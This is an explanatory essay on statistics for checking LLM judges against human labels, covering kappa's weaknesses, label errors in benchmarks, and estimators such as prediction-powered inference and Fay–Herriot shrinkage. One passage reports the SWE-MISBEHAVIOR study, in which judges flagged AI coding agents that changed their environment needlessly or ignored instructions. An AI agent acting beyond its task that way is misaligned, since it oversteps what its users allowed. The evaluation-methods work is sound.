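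User's accuracy for the rarer class also falls, from 90% to 50%, 32% and 8%. A defender could rightly say that kappa reflects this decline, and that the map is worse for a user in the region with 1% prevalence. But that is a reason to report user's accuracy for each region, and it undermines some supporters' claim that kappa is largely independent of prevalence.

Prevalence also makes it hard to choose a sensible minimum kappa before a project starts, because the value depends on class totals that nobody knows yet. Scales for interpreting kappa don't help, since they are arbitrary, as Landis and Koch admitted of theirs. A kappa of 0.597 is "moderate" on their scale and "good" on the one Fleiss published in 1981.

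The criticism changed practice slowly. Foody cites a 2019 review by Morales-Barquero and colleagues, which found that half of the relevant papers published after *Death to Kappa* still reported the coefficient. He suggests that precedent, a sense of obligation and convenient software kept it in use. He still accepts kappa for measuring agreement among people who interpret the same images. One of the first remote sensing papers on kappa, by Congalton and Mead in 1983, used it for that purpose.

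### Kappa for LLM judges

Developers who use an LLM judge usually check its verdicts against people's, and many report kappa. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, had three models judge how chatbots replied to users showing signs of psychosis. Each model answered 448 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply validated a delusion. Kappa against the human consensus ranged from 0.56 to 0.75.

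Foody's examples show that kappa doesn't handle imbalance well. Reese and colleagues preferred it to F1 because they expected mostly negative verdicts and thought it would. For the three models' majority vote, kappa was 0.97 on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help and 0.34 on whether it embellished the delusion. Reese and colleagues suggest that embellishment is harder to define, which is plausible. But a rarer "yes" would also lower kappa, and we can't tell the two explanations apart from kappa alone.

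*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) makes the broadest case for kappa in AI. It tested 21 AI judges from nine providers on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, where people compared pairs of chatbot answers, the judges' raw agreement with people was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than their kappa, and 39 points higher on average. The paper calls this gap "kappa deflation" and recommends making a chance-corrected figure the headline.

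Some gap is unavoidable. The formula for kappa implies that

p_o − κ = (1 − p_o) × p_e / (1 − p_e)

so every imperfect judge has a kappa below its raw agreement, unless expected agreement is zero. The size of the gap on MT-Bench is more surprising, and part of it comes from how the study handled ties. Its raw agreement excludes every comparison that people called a tie. Its kappa appears to include them, because the researchers put expected agreement at about one-third, as for three equally common labels. The two published numbers therefore seem to describe different sets of cases. The table estimates the missing figures for the average judge.

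| | Ties left out | Ties counted |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 83% (published) | 63% to 67% (estimated) |
| Kappa | 0.66 (estimated) | 0.44 (published) |

The estimate of 63% uses the study's value for expected agreement, and the estimate of 67% assumes that the judges never answered "tie". The estimate of 0.66 assumes that people preferred each position equally often. Correcting for chance lowers the figure by only about 17 to 22 points on either set of cases, so roughly half of the published gap comes from leaving ties out of one measure. Norman and colleagues are still right that 83% is less impressive than it sounds, because a coin toss would score 50% on the comparisons without ties.

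An accident with another of their benchmarks, RewardBench, shows how much kappa depends on the mix of labels. Its standard loader always puts the better answer in position A. Because the human label was therefore always "A", expected agreement equaled observed agreement, and kappa was 0.000 for every judge. After the researchers shuffled the positions, the same judges had kappas between 0.62 and 0.90. The zero was reasonable in that a judge could have reached perfect raw agreement on the unshuffled test by always answering "A", but it didn't distinguish good judges from bad ones.

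### When violations are rare

Safety tests often look for rare events, which is where kappa behaves most strangely. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), LLM judges read the logs of AI coding agents and flagged actions that went beyond the task. Three people also labelled 200 of the runs, and their majority vote became the human label.

| Judge | Question | Raw agreement | Kappa |
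|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Did the agent change its environment needlessly? | 98.0% | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Did it fail to read the right files? | 85.0% | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Did it fail to read the right files? | 96.5% | 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Did it fail to follow the instructions? | 68.5% | −0.12 |

Do and colleagues attribute the values below zero largely to the rarity of violations. That explanation fits the question about the environment, on which Claude and the human majority disagreed about only four runs. If violations were the rare label, a kappa of −0.01 means that Claude and the majority never flagged the same run. One shared violation would have raised kappa to about 0.32. The majority can have found at most three violations, and a judge that catches half of all violations would miss all three one time in eight. The 200 runs therefore contained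 too few violations to test the judge, whichever coefficient is used.

Rare labels do little to explain the other low kappa values. Calculating from Gemini's figures, about 85% of the human labels for the question about files were the more common answer, so a judge that always gave that answer would have matched Claude's agreement of 85%. On following instructions, random labels at the same rates would have agreed about 72% of the time, more often than Claude and the people did. Here kappa shows a weakness that is not visible in raw agreement. *Exposía* (2026), a study of how people grade academic writing, similarly traced some of its negative coefficients to rare labels and others to identifiable faults in the grading instructions.

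In the extreme case where both raters give every item the same score, kappa is undefined because its formula becomes zero divided by zero. Reporting it as 0.00 is only a convention. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for an attribute on which two raters agreed about all 14 models, although perfect agreement normally gives a kappa of 1.

### PABAK and AC1

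Many AI researchers now report other coefficients beside kappa or instead of it. PABAK, the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, sets expected agreement between two labels at one-half, which gives

PABAK = 2p_o − 1

PABAK is the two-class version of the alternative that Foody discussed in 1992, and Stehman's objection applies to it in full. It is raw agreement on a different scale, so it contains no further information about the raters.

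Gwet's AC1 has the same general form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For two labels, its expected agreement is 2π(1 − π), where π is the share of cases given one of the labels, averaged over the two raters. As a label becomes rare, kappa's expected agreement approaches 1 but AC1's approaches 0, which leaves AC1 close to raw agreement. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites Vach and Gerke's warning that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model rather than repairing the same estimate.

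In *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions in Bangla, two raters each approved 95% of the pairs they checked and agreed on 90.4% of them. For the same ratings, kappa was −0.011, PABAK 0.808 and AC1 0.894. The paper attributes the low kappa to the skewed labels, but does not claim high agreement beyond chance.

That caution is justified. If each rater rejected 5% of the pairs and they disagreed on 9.6%, they both rejected only about 0.2%, compared with about 0.25% expected if they had rated independently. So the raters agreed that most of the material was good, which AC1 reflects, but their agreement on which pairs were bad was no better than chance. This does limited harm to the dataset, because a pair was kept only if both raters approved it. It would be a serious problem for a safety test that relies on people to recognise rare violations.

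*Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) defends kappa on these grounds. It compares the stage at which AI product recommendations failed, using matched sets of 7,763 failures for OpenAI and Anthropic. The stages agreed in 95.1% of cases, but about 96% of the failures in each set fell into the same stage, so the agreement expected by chance was 93.0% and kappa was 0.29. The paper calls 0.29 "more honest" than 95.1%. Kappa is a better guide to whether the less common failures coincide, but a count of those failures would be more useful than kappa.

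None of these coefficients is safe for comparing operating conditions. Suppose an LLM judge grades the document-reading assistant's answers, and the judge flags 90% of the wrong ones and passes 90% of the right ones on every kind of page.

| Condition | Assistant's answers that are wrong | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 | Flagged answers that are really wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean scans | 5% | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 32% |
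| Poor scans | 20% | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 69% |
| Handwriting | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 90% |

The judge seems best on handwriting when measured by kappa, and best on clean scans when measured by AC1. PABAK is the same across conditions and does not reflect the fact that two-thirds of the flags on clean scans are false alarms. A developer could make the judge look better in either condition by choosing which coefficient to report.

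### Agreement between raters and accuracy against a reference

How much of the remote sensing case applies to an LLM judge depends on what the human labels are. JudgeBench, one of Norman and colleagues' three benchmarks, labels answers by objective correctness. A verdict that differs from the label is therefore an error, as it is for a map maker, and the whole case against kappa applies. The useful figures are the share of wrong answers the judge catches (producer's accuracy) and the share of its flags that are right (user's accuracy). A developer also needs error rates of this kind to correct a system's score for the judge's mistakes.

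MT-Bench records which of two answers people preferred, and people can reasonably differ. Here the human is a second rater, as Cohen assumed, so Foody's objection that chance is irrelevant is much weaker. Two raters who both answer "acceptable" almost every time will often agree without examining anything. A tester needs to know whether their labels carry any information, so a coefficient that gives such raters no credit is useful.

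The other criticisms still apply to kappa between two raters. It depends on prevalence, the scales for interpreting it are arbitrary, and its value doesn't show which labels the raters disagreed on. Cohen's model of chance is also doubtful, because people don't label at random at a fixed rate. The closest substitute for per-class accuracy is agreement on each label separately, which is twice the number of cases to which both raters gave the label, divided by the total number of times the two raters gave it. This is the same calculation as F1, and it doesn't require treating either rater as correct. For the rejected pairs in *BanTMedQA*, it is about 4%.

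High agreement of any kind doesn't show that the raters are correct. When Norman and colleagues ran the small model Qwen 3 8B several times on the same MT-Bench comparisons, its verdicts had a reliability of 0.992, where 1 is complete agreement. The researchers showed every pair of answers in both orders, yet the model chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time.

For a yes-or-no judgment, four counts are the most useful thing to publish: how often both raters said yes, both said no, only the first said yes, and only the second said yes. They take up less space than a discussion of which coefficient to trust, and readers can calculate any of the coefficients from them. Foody likewise recommends publishing the full confusion matrix for maps, from which anyone who still wants kappa can calculate it.

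## How far can the reference answers be trusted?

Accuracy is calculated as if the reference labels were correct, but any large set of labels contains errors. These errors can change an accuracy estimate by tens of percentage points. When they are more common in one condition than in another, a system can appear to perform poorly in a condition where it performs well.

### Who labels the sample, and how

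In map making, the "response design" is all the rules for deciding whether the map is right at a sampled point. Olofsson and colleagues say the reference labels should be considerably more accurate than the map. Assessors can achieve this by using better evidence than the map makers had or by studying the same images more carefully.

The rules also have to settle borderline cases in advance. If "forest" means land with more than 70% tree cover, interpreters need a way to measure tree cover within a pixel, such as counting how many points of a grid fall on trees. Tyukavina and colleagues ask map producers to publish these rules, the sources and dates of the evidence, and the interpreters' training. They also grade assessments by independence, giving the lowest grade to producers who check a map against a held-back part of their own training data. The middle grade requires a separate sample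 and interpreters who don't know the map's label for each point. The highest grade also requires an outside organisation to carry out the assessment.

Expert interpreters often disagree. In two studies that Tyukavina and colleagues cite, they differed on about 30% of cases in one and up to 40% in the other. In a third study, they agreed on 88% of cases overall, but on 94% for water and only 46% for disturbed land, so reference labels, like maps, are less reliable under some conditions. Interpreters commonly label each point separately, then discuss the points on which they differ until they agree. They can also record a second-choice label and how confident they were. The protocol warns against dropping the low-confidence points, which would leave only the easier ones, and against using second-choice labels to excuse the map's errors.

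### Small label errors and rare classes

Suppose 2% of a region has been deforested. A map classifies 90% of each class correctly, the reference labels are right for 95% of each class, and the map's errors are independent of the errors in the labels. The table shows the results for 10,000 pixels.

| | Really deforested | Really not deforested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pixels | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
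| Mapped as deforestation | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
| Reference label is deforestation | 190 | 490 | 680 |
| Both | 171 | 49 | 220 |

The assessor sees only the totals, and so estimates that deforestation covers 6.8% of the region, more than three times the true figure. The assessor also calculates the map's producer's accuracy as 220/680, or 32%, although the map finds 90% of the deforestation. Most of the error comes from the 490 false deforestation labels, because 5% of the very common class is more than all of the rare one.

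The same error rates do less harm for a class that covers 20% of the area. In an example from Foody that Tyukavina and colleagues repeat, producer's accuracy appears to be 76% instead of 90%. In Foody's extreme case, the reference labels are 80% accurate, and a class that covers 0.5% of the map is estimated to cover 20.3%.

Errors in the reference labels that are independent of a map's errors usually make the map look less accurate than it is, while errors the two share make it look more accurate. Foody (2024), in *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment*, used simulations to show that the bias depends on both the kind of error and how common each class is. Radoux and Bogaert, whose work the CEOS protocol describes, simulated maps with accuracies from 80% to 93%, and sets of reference labels that each shared half their errors with one map. In every case, the map that shared errors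 with the reference labels appeared most accurate, although the true accuracies differed by as much as 13 points. An LLM judge that makes the same errors as the model it grades would presumably inflate that model's score in a similar way.

Collecting more labels of the same quality doesn't remove the bias. If a two-class map is right 90% of the time, checking it against 10,000 labels that are 95% accurate would give an apparent accuracy of about 86% (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05), which is 4 points too low. With only 100 labels that are 99% accurate, the typical error, including sampling error, would be about 3 points. Tyukavina and colleagues therefore advise improving the labels, rather than adding more, once the bias exceeds the sampling error.

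### Wrong answer keys in benchmarks

Benchmark makers face the same problem, and it grows as models improve. Suppose 6% of the answers in an answer key are wrong. If a model is right on 60% of the questions, about 8% of its answers marked wrong are actually right. If it is right on 98%, that share rises to about three-quarters.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists audit six benchmarks. They traced 308 apparent errors to their source. In 194 cases the question or the reference solution was at fault, in 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer, and only 19 were the model's own errors. One automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key wrote the same value as √6P/18.

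The table shows average scores over repeated attempts, before and after the physicists corrected the grading and repaired or removed flawed questions.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol, before | GPT-5.6 Sol, after | Gemini 3.1 Pro, before | Gemini 3.1 Pro, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | 83.0% | 92.1% | 86.5% | 90.9% |
| PRISM-Physics | 13.0% | 94.6% | 11.3% | 87.8% |
| PHYBench | 26.5% | 90.2% | 46.5% | 89.9% |
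| HLE-Physics | 47.3% | 78.7% | 41.0% | 64.9% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% | 87.2% | 50.5% | 78.1% |
| CritPt | 32.3% | 87.5% | 17.7% | 54.6% |

Before the audit, GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to be 70 points worse on PRISM-Physics than on UGPhysics, but afterwards it was slightly better on PRISM-Physics. Gemini's 20-point lead on PHYBench also disappeared. On CritPt, the correction widened GPT's lead over Gemini from about 15 points to 33.

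Some of these corrections are more convincing than others. For four of the benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions on which every one of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts had been marked wrong, so they would have missed any wrong key that matched a wrong answer. On HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, they removed 86 of 202 questions. GPT's average number of correct answers barely changed, from about 96 to 91, so its score rose mainly because there were fewer questions. The new score holds for the original test only if GPT would have done about as well on repaired versions of the removed questions as on the questions that remained. The correction to CMT-Benchmark is more convincing because the physicists reviewed every question, repaired 29 and kept 49 of the 50, and GPT's score still rose by 26 points.

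Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists. They first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. When they went back to the physicists who had set those problems, the physicists found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers matched all the corrected solutions. Its final score was 49 out of 50. To avoid using an LLM judge, which they considered an extra source of error, the researchers asked for numbers instead of formulas wherever possible. Even so, two questions turned out not to specify which convention to use, so the key had to accept more than one answer.

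Experts can check a corrected calculation, so there is little reason to doubt Astra's score. But disagreement with a model is a poor way to choose which reference answers to review, because it misses errors that the model and the reference answers share. A safer audit would also have experts solve a random sample of the questions the model was marked right on, without seeing the reference answer or the model's answer.

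### A language gap created by grading

When grading errors depend on the condition, they can easily be mistaken for weak performance in that condition. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) examined MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems translated from English into ten languages. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. Errors in grading and translation made the model look weak in French. The grading program applied English punctuation rules, so it read the French "2.000", meaning two thousand, as 2. Some translations were also wrong. One German version gave a discount on "each additional glass" instead of every second glass.

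Allowing for French number formats raised GPT-5's French score by 10 points, and correcting the questions added another 8.4. Its English score also rose, and the gap between the two languages shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2. Gemma 3 27B's score in Bengali rose from 45.2% to 91.2%, mainly because the new program could read Bengali digits.

Peter and colleagues retranslated questions that most strong models had failed, and kept revising them until models could solve them. This step biases the results towards finding no gap between languages. The objection doesn't apply to the number-format corrections, which account for more than half of GPT-5's improvement in French. Some gaps also remained after the corrections. The smaller model GPT OSS 20B still scored 81.2% in Swahili and 99.6% in English.

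### Correcting a judge's pass rate

If people grade a sample of the same answers as an LLM judge, a tester can estimate how often the judge makes each kind of mistake and correct for it. Sensitivity is the chance that the judge passes a right answer, and specificity is the chance that it fails a wrong one. If θ is the true share of right answers, the pass rate p that the judge reports will on average be

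p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

The first term is the right answers that it passes, and the second is the wrong answers that it passes by mistake. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges. The correction requires both error rates, so a single agreement figure such as kappa is not enough.

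Suppose a judge passes 80% of a chatbot's answers in English and 80% in Swahili, but is less reliable in Swahili.

| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Observed pass rate | 80% | 80% |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Correction | 0.70 / 0.85 | 0.50 / 0.55 |
| Estimated true rate | 82% | 91% |

The equal pass rates hide a difference in accuracy of about nine points. Of every 1,000 Swahili answers, 909 are right, but the judge fails 136 of those and passes 27 of the 91 wrong answers. The same judge could also create a difference in pass rates where accuracy is equal. If the chatbot were right 90% of the time in both languages, the judge would pass 86.5% of its English answers and 79.5% of its Swahili answers.

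### When the correction becomes unstable

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often. Dividing by J magnifies every error in the numerator, so the correction becomes unstable as J approaches zero. Lee and colleagues give the variance as

Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / J²

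where n is the number of answers the judge grades, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and right answers used to measure its errors. Suppose the judge grades 1,000 answers in each language, and people have identified 100 right and 100 wrong ones for calibration. The 95% margin is then ±5.2 points in English and ±12.5 in Swahili. The difference between the languages has a margin of ±13.5 points, so these labels would not establish that it exists.

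A tester with so few human labels may do better without the judge. If people graded a random 200 of the Swahili answers, their grades alone would give a margin of about ±4 points. Lee and colleagues compared using human labels directly with using them to correct a judge. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, and using the labels directly would have been more precise for all seven. On an easier benchmark, a judge based on GPT-4.1 mini did well enough to make the correction worthwhile.

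When events are rare, small errors can greatly change the corrected figure, even if J is fairly high. Foody's class that covers 0.5% of the map had an estimated area of 20.3%, which the correction turns back into exactly 0.5%. But if sampling error had made the estimate 21%, the corrected figure would be 1.7%, and at 20% it would be zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to 65,704 pairs that a model had classified as similar or not. The model's specificity was 91/94, so it would wrongly call about 3.2% of dissimilar pairs similar, and the study set the corrected share of similar pairs to zero whenever the observed share was below that. If the observed share were 5%, the corrected share would be 2.2%, but one more mistake among the 94 calibration pairs would lower it to 0.9%.

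If the judge reports no failures, the correction can't recover the ones it missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with AI agents that handle transactions, in which the judge found no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23. When the observed defect rate is zero, the formula gives zero or a negative number, whatever the judge's sensitivity.

### Error rates borrowed from another condition

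Human labels are expensive, so testers may want to measure a judge's errors once and reuse the result. Lee and colleagues show that this is valid when the share of right answers changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. For the Swahili answers above, using the English error rates would give an estimate of 82% instead of 91%, because the judge's error rates differ between the two languages.

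Fiedler (2026) found in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that real judges can fail this condition badly. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro questions with known answers. When Mistral Large judged the answers, J was 0.40 in mathematics and 0.09 in biology for Gemma, and 0.52 and 0.38 for Qwen. Gemma's true accuracy in biology was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

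| Method, biology | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's scores, uncorrected | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The shared correction more than doubled the worse model's apparent lead, and its interval excluded the true difference. Separate error rates avoided that mistake but gave an interval too wide to be useful. A method that starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to refine them got the direction right, but its estimate of 14.9 points was too high. Fiedler asks testers to publish sensitivity, specificity and J with their intervals, and to state whether the compared models share error rates. When J is low, he advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the estimator with the most favourable result.

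Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, address the shortage of human labels in another way. Their method estimates a single model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but limits the error rates to a range that is plausible given the human labels for that model. This introduces some bias but makes the estimate steadier. One version divides the answers into strata and uses separate error rates for each. In tests with strata based on the judge's confidence, this lowered the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative tested. The same equations would apply to strata based on language or input quality, but each stratum would need its own human labels.

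## What can be reported where test cases are few?

A judge that makes different errors in different conditions needs separate human labels for each, so most conditions end up with only a few. Suppose people check 20 pages of each of 20 types of document that the document-reading assistant handles, and find that it read 18 of the 20 letters correctly. Its accuracy on letters is 90%, and the usual formula gives a 95% margin of ±13 points, or a range from 77% to an impossible 103%. For small samples, a better choice is the interval that Edwin Wilson published in 1927. For a share p correct out of n cases, with z = 1.96, its limits are

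[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 18 letters right out of 20, Wilson's interval runs from 70% to 97%, so the assistant may be wrong on as many as three letters in ten or as few as three in a hundred. If all 20 letters were right, the usual formula would give a margin of error of zero, while Wilson's interval would run from 84% to 100%.

Comparing many conditions produces more false alarms. If each of 20 independent comparisons has a 5% chance of showing a gap that isn't real, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which leaves 0.25% for each. This controls false alarms but makes real weaknesses hard to detect. If the assistant is normally 90% accurate and answers 20 questions of each type, the tester could flag only the types with 13 or fewer right answers. A type with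 a true accuracy of 75% would score that low only 21% of the time. Without the correction, the cutoff would be 15 right answers, and the tester would catch that type 59% of the time.

More labels would solve both problems, but labeling takes work. Statisticians have also found ways to use information the tester already has, such as automatic grades for the unchecked pages and results from other conditions.

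### Correcting cheap predictions with a few labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced under that name in 2023, combines a cheap prediction for every case with trusted labels for a random few. Let f be the prediction and y the trusted label. With N cases in total and n of them labelled, the estimated accuracy is

A = (1/N) Σ f_j + (1/n) Σ (y_i − f_i)

where the first sum covers all the cases and the second covers only the labelled ones. The first term is the average prediction, and the second corrects it by the average error found in the labelled sample.

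For example, an LLM judge grades 20,000 handwritten pages and passes 60% of them. People then check a random 100.

| | People: right | People: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: right | 46 | 10 | 56 |
| Judge: wrong | 4 | 40 | 44 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The judge passed 56 of these pages and people passed 50, so the judge's pass rate is about 6 points too high. The corrected estimate is 60 − 6 = 54%. Its margin is ±7.2 points, compared with ±9.8 for the human labels alone.

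The margin is narrower because it depends on how much the judge's errors, y − f, vary, and they vary less than the labels. The correction removes any constant error, such as when a judge scores every case too high by the same amount. The method also avoids dividing by Youden's J, which makes the estimate unstable when the judge is weak. But if the judge's errors varied more than the labels, the estimate would be less precise than one from the labels alone.

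A tuned version guards against this by choosing how far to rely on the predictions:

A = ȳ + λ(F − f̄)

Here ȳ and f̄ are the averages of the labels and the predictions in the labelled sample, and F is the average prediction over all the cases. Setting λ to 0 removes the judge's predictions from the estimate, and setting it to 1 gives the original estimator. The best value is the covariance of y and f divided by the variance of f, which is the slope of the regression line of y on f. In the example, λ is 0.18/0.2464, or 0.73. The estimate becomes 50 + 0.73 × (60 − 56) = 52.9%, with a margin of ±6.7 points.

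Both formulas were already known in survey sampling. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the original version is algebraically identical to an estimator that Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published in 1976, and that the tuned version is the generalized regression estimator. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) draws the same parallels and adds that the newer literature mostly goes beyond means and totals to quantities such as regression coefficients.

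The tuned formula also shows how many human labels a judge can replace. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the human ones, tuning multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ². *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) concludes that a study that would need n* human labels without a judge still needs at least n*(1 − ρ²) with one, however many cases the judge grades. If ρ² is 0.7, a study that would need 200 labels needs 65 when the judge grades 2,000 cases, and can never need fewer than 60. For the handwritten pages, ρ² is 0.53, so the 384 labels needed for a margin of ±5 points would fall to about 182 at best. The saving is useful, but 182 labels is still far more than 20 per condition.

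### The same estimator on maps

Map makers have been doing nearly the same calculation since 1982, when Card described the post-stratified estimator for land cover maps. It is the area-weighted estimate applied to a simple random sample. If "judge: right" and "judge: wrong" were two classes on a map covering 60% and 40% of the area, the estimate would be

0.60 × 46/56 + 0.40 × 4/44 = 52.9%

This equals the tuned estimate. When the label and the prediction are each yes or no, the regression slope λ is 46/56 − 4/44, which makes the two formulas the same.

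Lu, Kluger and colleagues (2024) compared the methods on real and simulated data in *Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps*. They measured the benefit by effective sample size, the number of reference points that would give an equally narrow interval without the map. For deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon, with 1,386 reference points, prediction-powered inference multiplied the effective sample size by 1.8 and the post-stratified estimator by 1.9. In a simulation of maize area in Iowa, the two methods gave nearly identical intervals. The effective sample size increased almost sixfold with a map that was 96% accurate, but only 1.2-fold with one that was 73% accurate.

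Lu and colleagues' largest gain on real data, 16.7-fold, was for the coefficient of income in a regression of United States house prices on income, night-time light and road length. The coefficient of road length gained only 1.6-fold. They suspect that income did so well because they had true incomes for every location and the maps' errors in the other variables barely affected its coefficient. Accuracy within a condition is a mean, like the area of maize, rather than a regression coefficient, so a tester's gains should be closer to those for area.

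The best intervals for the Amazon, with a gain of about 2.4-fold, came from using a map to define the strata before sampling. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar advantage from using automatic scores before sampling AI answers. The researchers sorted the answers into ten bins by score, sampled each bin in proportion to its size, and took a weighted average of the human labels. Using the scores again to correct the result reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5% in the main tests. A tester who has the judge's scores before choosing which pages to check can therefore get most of the benefit without the correction.

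More elaborate sampling can reduce error but make confidence intervals less reliable. When Liu and colleagues used early human labels to decide where to collect later ones, error fell for 17 of 19 question-answering systems, but the 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

### Labels from the wrong condition

Mozer shows that estimating one correction from all the labels and applying it to every group biases comparisons whenever the judge's average error differs between groups, and that collecting more labels doesn't reduce the bias. In the example of the judge that passed 80% of a chatbot's answers in both English and Swahili, the true shares of right answers were 82% and 91%. With equal numbers of labels in each language, the pooled correction would be about +7 points. The chatbot would then appear to be about 87% accurate in both languages, which would hide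 the real gap of 9 points.

The remedy is to correct each condition with its own labels, which brings back the problem of small samples. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) offers a partial solution. The study tested whether three language models changed the substance of their answers to election questions when users stated their race or party. This required 72 comparisons, and people labelled only 40 pairs of answers for each. For each comparison, the method uses the labels from the other 71 to learn a curve that converts the judge's scores into human ones, then corrects the converted scores with the comparison's own labels. The intervals became narrower, and they are valid even if the comparisons differ from one another.

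The conversion has to be curved, however, because Emmenegger and colleagues prove that a straight-line conversion adds nothing to the tuned estimator in large samples, since tuning already rescales the predictions. They also found that choosing λ from so few labels makes the intervals too narrow, because the same labels are used to choose λ and to measure the remaining error. In a test where they knew the true values, fixing λ at 1 brought the share of intervals that contained the true value closer to the stated coverage.

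### Pulling noisy conditions toward the rest

Small area estimation goes further by using results from other conditions to adjust the estimate itself. Statisticians developed it for surveys that have many respondents in total but few in any one district. Its standard model comes from a 1979 paper by Fay and Herriot on incomes in small places in the United States.

The model has two parts. The measured accuracy z_i in condition i equals the true accuracy plus sampling error with variance d_i. The true accuracy equals a prediction m_i, plus a real difference between conditions with variance σ². The prediction may be a common average or a regression on something known about each condition, such as the judge's average score there. The resulting estimate is

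γ_i z_i + (1 − γ_i) m_i, where γ_i = σ² / (σ² + d_i)

The weight γ_i is the share of the variation that reflects real differences. With few labels, d_i is large and the estimate moves toward the prediction, but as the number of labels grows, γ_i approaches 1 and the estimate approaches the condition's own result.

Suppose the assistant averages 90% across the 20 document types, the standard deviation σ of its true accuracies across types is 5 points, and it gets 15 of 20 leases right, or 75%. The sampling variance is 0.75 × 0.25/20, or about 94 in squared percentage points, and σ² is 25. The weight on the lease result is 25/(25 + 94) = 0.21, and the estimate is 0.21 × 75 + 0.79 × 90, or about 87%. If the developer had tested 400 leases and got the same 75%, the weight would be 0.84 and the estimate 77%.

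This shrinkage reduces the false alarms that come from making many comparisons, because when a score based on a few pages is unusually low, the model attributes most of the shortfall to chance.

The formula can give too much weight to a perfect score. If all 20 answers are right, the estimated sampling variance is zero, so γ would be 1 and the model would give that result full weight, even though it is one of the least certain.

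### Results for 34 task types

Kawano and colleagues compared the plain average of the labels, both prediction-powered estimators and four versions of the Fay–Herriot model. They used data where they knew every answer, so they could measure each method's actual errors. Their benchmark data consist of 9,324 questions from the Open LLM Leaderboard, divided into 34 task types within five benchmarks. They repeatedly sampled 10% of the questions, about 27 per type, and estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 on each type.

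They tried three kinds of prediction: whether an earlier model specialising in mathematics got the question right, whether a small general model did, and what share of about 2,200 earlier models did. The last measures difficulty, and it correlated at 0.61 with phi-4's results, compared with 0.31 and 0.33 for the two single models. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared) in percentage points, averaged over 100 samples. Coverage is for 95% intervals when difficulty is the prediction.

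| Estimator | Mathematics model | General model | Difficulty | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 93.5% |
| Prediction-powered | 10.6 | 10.5 | 7.4 | 94.3% |
| Tuned | 8.0 | 8.2 | 7.4 | 94.2% |
| Fay–Herriot on labels only | 7.8 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 94.1% |
| Fay–Herriot on tuned estimates | 7.5 | 7.1 | 6.1 | 94.4% |
| Fay–Herriot on labels only, with benchmark groups | 7.4 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 94.6% |
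| Fay–Herriot on tuned estimates, with benchmark groups | 7.2 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 94.2% |

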